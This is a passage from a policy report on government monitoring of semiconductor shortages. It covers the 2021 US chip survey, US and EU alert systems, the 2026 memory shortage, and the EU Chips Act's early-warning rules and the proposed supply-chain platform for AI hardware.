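Chip companies stood to receive the subsidies and users wanted more supply, so both groups of respondents had reason to name factory capacity as the problem. They were probably right, since waiting times rise steeply when factories run at 90% of capacity or more. But a worldwide lack of capacity is not in itself a reason to build the new plants in the United States. The department justified building them there with a separate argument, that a closure abroad could stop US production.

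New plants also could not fix the shortage that respondents described. Intel expected its Ohio factories, which the department cited as progress, to start production in late 2025, almost four years after the results came out. Congress passed the subsidies in July 2022.

### Did the survey warn anyone?

The shortage was already well known when the department asked about it. The average lead time for chips, as tracked by the research firm Susquehanna, had risen every month since January 2021. The consultancy AlixPartners expected car makers to build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year because of the shortage.

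| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Average lead times begin nine straight monthly rises |
| September 2021 | Lead times reach 21.7 weeks; the department sends out its questions; latest stock figures |
| 8 November 2021 | Deadline for answers |
| 25 January 2022 | Results published |
| Early 2023 | DRAM makers' stocks reach 31 weeks, by TechInsights' estimate |

The stock figures were four months old when they were published. A company with five days of stock replaces it about 24 times in four months, so the figures were a poor guide to its stock in January.

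Sales of phones and PCs fell during 2022, and many chip markets had a surplus by the end of the year, although car makers still lacked some older chips. Memory had been plentiful in 2021 too, so the DRAM figure is an extreme case and doesn't show a reversal of the shortage in the survey. But a buyer who read the results and ordered extra chips at a 21.7-week lead time would have received them around the end of June 2022, when demand for consumer electronics was already weakening.

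Respondents reasonably expected the shortage to last at least six months, but a single survey could not show when it would end. If the department had asked the same companies the six-month question every quarter, a narrowing gap between the chips they wanted and the chips they expected to get would have been an early sign that the shortage was easing.

The survey was more useful for diagnosing the shortage. It identified the kinds of chip in shortest supply, which public sales totals do not show, and found unusually high prices for some chips used in cars and medical devices. The department promised to work on those chips with the companies concerned.

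### The power to compel answers

The department had the legal power to carry out its threat to compel answers to the survey, but had not used it by the time it published. In 2021, Section 705 of the Defense Production Act let the government demand records and sworn testimony, by subpoena if necessary, including for studies of the country's industrial base. Wilful refusal could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Few executives would want to risk prison, even though the fine would be insignificant to TSMC.

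Section 705 also barred officials from publishing or disclosing information that a company asked to keep confidential, unless the president decided that withholding it was contrary to the interest of national defence. Compelling companies to answer would therefore have helped officials much more than outside observers.

Shepardson reports that the United States could compel foreign chip companies with American operations to answer, which covers TSMC and Samsung. A small foreign supplier with no American business, such as a maker of glass cloth or couplings, would be much harder to compel. Even if every company answered, none could report duplicate orders that its customers had hidden from it.

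In early 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed American companies about their use of older Chinese chips, to look for dependence on China. The survey did not track stocks or delivery times for accelerators.

### Alerts about factory closures

In September 2021 the Commerce and State departments also began an early-alert system for chip factories abroad. Outbreaks of COVID-19 had closed plants in Malaysia and Vietnam, and American officials had been responding case by case. The two departments then monitored important plants, with help from embassies and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and worked with other governments on safety measures to keep them open.

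An embassy can report a closure the day it happens, but how much this alert helps a buyer depends on the buyer's stock. If a plant closes for three weeks and its customer has five days of chips, the customer loses about 16 days of production unless more chips are already in transit or another supplier can help. Even an alert on the first day leaves the customer only five days to find another supplier before its chips run out. The system was built for pandemic closures, so it would not have detected a slow rise in demand such as the one for T-glass.

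Agreements with allies took a similar approach. The department shared its survey findings with foreign governments, and in May 2022 the United States and the European Union said they would promote private efforts to make chip supply and demand more transparent. That December they agreed to warn each other of disruptions to chip supply. In February 2024 a supply-chain agreement among countries in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework came into force. It includes a network through which members can contact each other in a crisis. South Korea and Japan belong to the framework, but Taiwan, where nearly all advanced accelerators are made, does not.

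These arrangements help governments to share news of an event. They do not give them a regular count of HBM stocks or packaging capacity.

### The appeal over memory in 2026

On 3 June 2026, nine trade associations representing users of ordinary memory, including car makers, retailers, medical-device makers and internet providers, wrote to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries about an "urgent imbalance" in the memory market. NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026) asks for faster expansion of memory production, enough capacity for every part of the market, quicker approval of redesigned products, and close official tracking of supply and demand.

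As with glass cloth, the loudest complaints came from customers who were losing out to richer buyers. The letter came too late to serve as a warning, because contract prices had been rising steeply since late 2025. It also contains no figures for prices, stocks or delivery times, so officials could not have used it to measure the shortage.

Neither department immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment, according to CNA's *Automakers, retailers warn US memory-chip shortage is impacting prices*. In July the chip-industry group SEMI warned the administration that intervening would worsen the shortage (Constantin, 2026, *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*). SEMI represents an industry that gains from high prices, but its warning could still be right.

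By September the administration was preparing tariffs on imported chips to encourage memory production at home, according to Mint's *America is behind on memory chips*. The plan responded to the coalition's request for more American capacity, but tariffs would probably raise the prices it had complained about. The plan would also take years to work. The United States had one commercial memory plant, which made older products. Micron's first new factory in Idaho was due to begin increasing output in mid-2027, and its New York site in 2030.

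### Tariffs as a source of data

The closest thing to official monitoring of accelerators in 2026 came from tariff policy. In a January proclamation, the president imposed a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced chips, with an exemption for American data centres. He also told the Commerce Department to keep monitoring chip imports and to report by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff (EY, 2026). The department had not published that report by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

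*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, almost all without paying the duty. Because the exemption depends on how the chips will be used, customs officers need some evidence of where the chips are going. In principle, that evidence could show how much of the world's accelerator supply reaches American data centres.

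Import figures would be a poor measure of shortages because they record deliveries, not unfilled orders, and tariff policy can distort them. In August the administration was considering tariffs on servers and an end to the data-centre exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. Importers who expect a tariff have reason to bring servers in early, which would raise imports for a few months without any change in use.

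Customs data on memory would miss most HBM, because it enters the United States inside finished accelerators. SK Hynix is building the first US HBM packaging plant but does not expect mass production there until 2029.

A survey like the one in 2021 would suit HBM better than it suited car chips. Three makers and a small number of accelerator designers account for nearly the whole market, so officials would need perhaps a dozen responses instead of 150. Micron is American, Samsung has operations in Texas, and SK Hynix is building in the United States, so officials could require all three to answer.

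Customer names would again be the most valuable data. Officials who could see all three makers' order books could remove duplicate requests and calculate the real shortfall, but they could publish very little of the result without revealing one company's data. They would also have to work faster than in 2021, when the results came four months after the questions, because memory prices can change quickly. In early 2026, TrendForce expected them to almost double in three months.

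## The European Union's early-warning system for chips

The US survey was a one-time request to chip companies for figures, but the European Union responded to the same shortage by setting up permanent monitoring. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the system in February 2022, and the European Parliament and Council's *Chips Act* (2023) made it law in September 2023. Most of the law concerns research and new factories. Its rules on monitoring and crises, known as Pillar III, give the Commission broad monitoring duties but little power to demand data.

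### How the system works

The Commission first maps which products depend on chips, what the main user industries need, and where the EU relies on foreign suppliers. It uses public and commercial data and can ask companies for more, but they may refuse. It then uses the map to draw up a list of early-warning indicators, which it must review at least every two years.

Each EU country identifies its "key market actors", the companies whose failure would affect many others, and reports events that could disrupt them. The Commission also invites these companies and chip users to volunteer information. It sends its combined findings to the European Semiconductor Board, a body of national representatives that it chairs.

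A national authority that learns of a risk of serious disruption must alert the Commission, which must then call an extraordinary meeting of the Board. The Board can discuss buying chips jointly. The Commission also consults other countries and asks national authorities how well prepared their key companies are. Companies still don't have to answer questions at this stage.

Companies have to answer the Commission's questions only after the Council, which represents national governments, declares a crisis. For a crisis to be declared, a serious shortage of chips or their inputs must prevent essential products from being supplied or repaired, to the point that critical sectors such as health, energy or defence suffer serious harm. The Commission can then require companies established in the EU to report their production capacity and current disruptions. Companies that give false or incomplete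 answers face fines. The law's preamble lists normal and current stocks, lead times and expected output for the next three months as possible topics.

The rules are partly circular. The Commission needs concrete and reliable evidence before it can propose declaring a crisis. Figures on stocks and lead times would be some of the best evidence, but the Commission can demand them only after the declaration.

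A shortage of accelerators might never meet the legal test for a crisis, even if it delayed an AI developer by a year. Digital infrastructure is one of the critical sectors, but existing data centres keep running when a new training cluster is late.

### Which indicators suit AI hardware

Under the law, the Commission chooses the indicators, but the preamble gives examples. The table compares these examples with what outsiders can learn about AI hardware.

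| Example in the law | Can outsiders measure it for AI hardware? |
|---|---|
| Unusual increases in lead times | Poorly, because quotes become public only in scattered remarks |
| Availability of materials, intermediate products, equipment and skilled workers | Partly. Nittobo publishes its plans for T-glass, but TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity |
| Forecast demand in the EU and worldwide | Partly. Analysts sell forecasts, but order inflation can distort them |
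| Price surges beyond normal fluctuations | Well for ordinary DRAM, late for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and hardly at all for packaging |
| Accidents, attacks and natural disasters | Yes, often within days, but only after the event |
| Tariffs, export restrictions and other trade measures | Yes, once a government announces them |
| Closures, relocations and takeovers of key companies | Yes, for most large companies |

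The easiest items to observe are events, which give no advance warning. Lead times and available capacity can change before buyers feel a shortage, but companies mostly keep them private. Prices are easier to observe than lead times and capacity but give less warning. An alert set at a 25% quarterly rise in DRAM contract prices would not have triggered until the fourth quarter of 2025, well after spot prices had jumped. The system does not cover cooling equipment because the law applies only to the semiconductor supply chain.

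### The case against government monitoring

While the law was still a draft, the think tank SNV (Stiftung Neue Verantwortung) argued that governments were the wrong bodies to run such a system. It supported long-term mapping of who depends on whom, which governments need to decide on subsidies and export controls, but it objected to governments trying to anticipate shortages from detailed, constantly changing company data.

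SNV's first concern was that companies would not share the data. The draft did not explain how the Commission would keep company information from other agencies or from the US government. It also offered chipmakers nothing in return, since information flowed only from companies to governments. Expertise was another problem, because the Commission expected to need only nine additional full-time staff for the entire Chips Act.

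SNV argued that officials could do little even with good data. If an earthquake cuts the supply of one microcontroller, the effect depends on how much stock distributors and customers hold, whether another chip fits the product, and whether another factory can make the part. Only companies, not governments, can look for substitutes or move production.

SNV also compared analysts' one-year forecasts of the chip market with actual sales from 2014 to 2021. It reported an average error of "around 6 percent". Because this was measured on the market's growth rate, it is best read as about six percentage points. For example, if a $500 billion market was expected to grow by 10% but grew by 4%, the forecast was $30 billion too high. Errors of more than ten points were common, and every firm in the comparison predicted growth for 2015, when the market shrank.

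These errors show that total chip sales are hard to predict, but they are little evidence of whether a government could detect a shortage. Suppose one type of chip makes up 2% of the market and its makers can supply only 70% of what customers want. The missing sales equal 0.6% of the market, a tenth of the average forecasting error. Even a perfect forecast of total sales would not reveal this shortage, but lead times and stocks for that type of chip could. The Commission therefore doesn't need to forecast sales better than market analysts, but it does need the companies' data, so SNV's point about trust and incentives is the more serious objection.

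### The Commission's reasons

In 2022 the Commission argued that each industry monitored only its own supply chains. A carmaker knows what it has ordered but not what medical device makers want from the same factory. The Commission wanted to add up demand for each family of chips, which no single buyer can do.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanied its proposal for a new law, states that national monitoring systems would miss problems that cross borders. It also estimates that the 2021–22 chip shortage cost the European car industry more than €100 billion. Monitoring would cost far less. An evaluation attached to the report estimates the yearly cost at about €0.6 million for companies, €1.5 million for EU institutions and €1.5 million for national governments, or €3.6 million in total.

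If a shortage on the scale of 2021–22 happened once in 20 years, the average loss would be €5 billion a year. Monitoring would pay for itself by preventing less than 0.1% of that. But it prevents losses only if somebody receives the warning in time and can act on it, so the low cost doesn't resolve SNV's objection. The European Commission also warns that more than €1.5 trillion of economic activity could be at risk in a worst case. That figure is the entire yearly output of the vehicle and machinery industries, which both use chips, so it is a poor guide to what better warnings could save.

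### Slow progress until 2025

The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) found that the monitoring and crisis mechanisms were "still in the very early stages", although the EU had expected them to be available quickly. The law set no clear timetable, and the Commission needed outside expertise. The Commission signed a contract for it in September 2025, two years after the law came into force.

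By then the Commission had built two tools. SCAN, an internal system, uses customs data to track products for which the EU depends on foreign suppliers. It can reveal a long-standing dependence, but customs figures show a shortage only after it has begun. The other, set up in 2023, is an alert system through which companies can report disruptions. The Commission's evaluation calls it "under-used" and finds that industry relies on commercial networks for early warnings instead.

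The evaluation supports much of what SNV predicted. National authorities said that companies held back data because they did not know what it was for. Several countries had not submitted complete lists of their key companies. About 20 Commission staff worked on the whole Chips Act, compared with about 120 initially in the American office for chip subsidies.

Companies also received little in return, as SNV had expected. The Commission shared most of its results with governments but not with industry, partly for confidentiality and partly because a warning could frighten buyers into ordering more and make a shortage worse. The second concern is reasonable, because order inflation can spread quickly. But buyers can't prepare for a shortage they haven't heard about, so secrecy leaves the response to governments, which can do little on their own.

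The European Commission and national governments also tested voluntary reporting as part of a study of economic security, using surveys, workshops and interviews to ask companies about their chip use, stocks, suppliers and customers. According to the Commission, companies provided too little information for a thorough understanding of the supply chain or its bottlenecks.

### The Nexperia disruption

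The early-warning system's first serious test came weeks after the Commission signed its support contract. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, made wafers in Europe and sent them to China for low-cost assembly and packaging. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister issued an order concerning the company under a national law on the availability of goods. China soon imposed export controls on Nexperia's sites there, and the finished chips could not return to Europe.

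The European Commission writes that companies in the EU, the United States and Japan "sounded the alarm" about halted shipments. In its account, the Commission mentions no earlier warning from its own indicators or alert system. China eased the restrictions in early November, though uncertainty remained in December. Industry data suggested that the shortfall could cut the car industry's output by more than €5 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

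Changes in prices or lead times would not have predicted the trigger, which was two governments acting within days of each other. A good map of the supply chain could have shown in advance that European carmakers depended on chips that crossed into China and back, and which factories would stop first. Without one, the Commission had to create a small task force of national experts to gather evidence, because coordinating all 27 countries was too slow.

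The case also shows a limit to SNV's argument that governments can do little. Officials may be badly placed to manage a carmaker's chip stocks, and companies could look for substitutes themselves, but only governments could lift the restrictions. To resolve a trade dispute like this, officials need to know quickly who is affected and how long stocks will last.

The EU did not declare a crisis over Nexperia, or at any time before the evaluation, so the Commission has never used its power to compel answers. Some disruptions did not qualify because they affected industries that the law does not list as critical. The list includes transport but does not name car manufacturing.

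In November 2025, officials from all 27 EU countries rehearsed their response to a fictional chip shortage. They concluded that decision-makers need a mandate to collect reliable data even before a crisis. The European Commission reached the same view in June 2026, writing that information on supplier relationships, capacities and inventories is "at the hands of the industry". Without this information, the report says, officials find it almost impossible to judge when to intervene.

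The Commission's account of the memory shortage relies heavily on data that other observers can buy and that its monitoring system did not produce. Its June 2026 report cites Counterpoint Research for market shares, TrendForce for the competition between HBM and ordinary DRAM, and the research firm IBS for the size of the shortage. IBS estimated that supply would meet only 56–66% of demand for HBM.

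### A platform run by companies

The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would replace the 2023 law. It would help companies set up a shared supply-chain platform for exchanging aggregated, commercially non-sensitive information. The accompanying impact assessment describes a trusted intermediary that collects the data and gives members a combined picture of supply risks. The Commission would pay to set up the platform, and the companies would run it.

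This is close to what SNV recommended in 2022, because companies would do the monitoring and get something in return for their data. Membership would be voluntary except for certain publicly funded projects. Members would largely choose what data to share, and the European Commission expects the data to include lead times and the quantities suppliers can promise.

The proposal also gives the Commission a new power to use before a crisis. After an alert, it could ask the platform for information. If the answer was not good enough, it could send compulsory requests to individual companies, but only to those that had not joined the platform.

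The Commission had considered a stronger version that would have let it demand detailed and even confidential data from any company at any time. It rejected both this and a separate proposal to require operators of critical infrastructure to use trusted chips, saying that each overlapped with other laws, notably on cybersecurity, and could harm the competitiveness of European chip users. Overlap with cybersecurity law is a better argument against the trusted-chip requirement than against requests for stock figures.

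### What the exemption encourages

The exemption gives companies a reason to join, but the savings in paperwork are small. The European Commission estimates that membership would cost a large company about €100,000 in the first year and €50,000 a year after that. Answering one compulsory request would cost about €2,800. A company would have to receive about 18 requests a year before membership became cheaper.

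The main attraction is therefore secrecy. If a company sees a 10% chance each year of receiving a compulsory request, paying €50,000 a year to avoid it makes sense when keeping the data from officials is worth about €500,000 to the company. A small distributor might not value secrecy that highly, but a dominant supplier, or one negotiating large contracts during a shortage, easily might. The companies with the most revealing data thus have the strongest reason to avoid individual requests by joining.

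Suppliers that join the platform would also help decide what members share. If every important supplier joined and the members agreed to report very little, the Commission would have no important supplier left to question. It could threaten the platform with penalties for a poor answer, but the platform cannot hand over data that its members never uploaded. A minimum reporting standard for members would reduce this problem, as would making the exemption depend on meeting it.

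The arrangement could still improve on the present one, in which the Commission gets little from voluntary requests and can't compel answers before a crisis. A platform that reported even rough lead times every week would give buyers a data series that does not exist today, and companies that did not join would have to answer requests after an alert.

### What aggregation can hide

Suppose 20 suppliers of equal size each quote a lead time of 12 weeks. One then loses access to its packaging plant, and its lead time rises to 52 weeks. The average rises only to 14 weeks, which could pass for normal variation, but a carmaker that has approved only that supplier's part will soon have to stop production. A disruption like Nexperia's could therefore be almost invisible in the platform's averages.

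The platform could report the spread of lead times as well as the average. Reporting that one supplier in 20 had more than doubled its lead time would reveal the problem without naming the company. But officials would then want to know which supplier and which chip, and they could not compel a supplier that was a member to answer.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is even harder to monitor without exposing company data, because almost any useful total from three makers would reveal something about each of them. The Commission suggests secure multi-party computation, but that would not solve this problem.

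In its impact assessment, the European Commission says that requests would not force companies to disclose commercially sensitive data, but also that they would give it "detailed datasets" for examining specific bottlenecks with high precision. This design cannot fully deliver both, because a supplier's stock of one scarce part is often both what officials need to know and what the supplier most wants to hide.

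### What industry wants

Chip companies and their customers broadly support more transparency but disagree with officials about who should hold the data. Participants in a Commission workshop on supply chains called for platforms that share real-time information on disruptions, capacity and supply while protecting commercial secrets. Companies told the Commission that competition law made them wary of sharing data, that different authorities sent them duplicate requests, and that they feared heavy paperwork in a crisis. Workshop participants and the European Semiconductor Industry Association wanted closer contact between industry and the Board.

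The evidence on industry's views is fairly thin. Only 16 supply-chain companies and seven industrial users answered the surveys for the European Commission's evaluation, although a public consultation drew 103 replies and the Commission held 17 workshops. Suppliers and users also want different things, as they did in the US survey, so despite general support for transparency, suppliers may not upload the figures users want.

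The 2023 law remains in force while Parliament and the Council consider its replacement, and they can change or remove the exemption. The first Chips Act took 19 months from proposal to adoption. At that pace, the new one would become law around January 2028, about when TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to start falling. Companies would still have to build the platform after that, so it will probably be too late for the present memory shortage. The Commission's blueprint for managing chip crises is due earlier, by the second quarter of 2027.

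### How much Europe can see

Even a perfect European system would provide little information about AI hardware. No EU company makes DRAM or HBM. The European Commission says the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, including AI chips. The factory that TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden will use processes of 12 nanometres and larger, mainly for cars and industry. Pilot production of leading-edge chips in the EU could begin between 2030 and 2033.

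During a declared crisis, the Commission can require companies established in the EU to answer questions about stocks in foreign plants that they run, hire or buy from. A European server maker could have to report what it knows about its Asian suppliers, but it usually knows only the delivery dates and quantities quoted to it, and can't say how much HBM Samsung has in storage. EU companies must also tell the Commission if a foreign government asks for data on their chip business, so that the Commission can request similar information. This could be useful if the United States repeated its 2021 survey.

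The Commission's power to act is just as limited. In a crisis, it can require certain factories in the EU to fill urgent orders first. The European Court of Auditors noted that this power could take effect only from 2028, when the first of these factories would be running. None of the four sites with the required status in late 2025 was due to make leading-edge accelerators or HBM, so the Commission could not use this power to get either.

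Europe has a much better view of chipmaking equipment. EU suppliers account for about 92% of the market for lithography machines, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. ASML's orders and delivery dates can show which chipmakers are preparing to expand, long before the new factories start production. They would help forecast supply several years ahead, though they can't show whether memory will run short next quarter. Two European companies, Merck and Air Liquide, also supply over half of the advanced chemicals that chipmakers use to deposit layers a few atoms thick.

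The EU can also learn from its own purchases. It is investing in AI Factories and larger Gigafactories, public-private computing centres that will need accelerators, memory and cooling. Project managers could record when they ordered each part, what delivery date the supplier quoted and when the part arrived. The Commission could make these records a condition of funding without waiting for a crisis. The sample would be small, and suppliers might insist on keeping some terms secret. But even a few dozen orders would give the Commission actual lead times for AI hardware, which neither its customs data nor its alert system provides.
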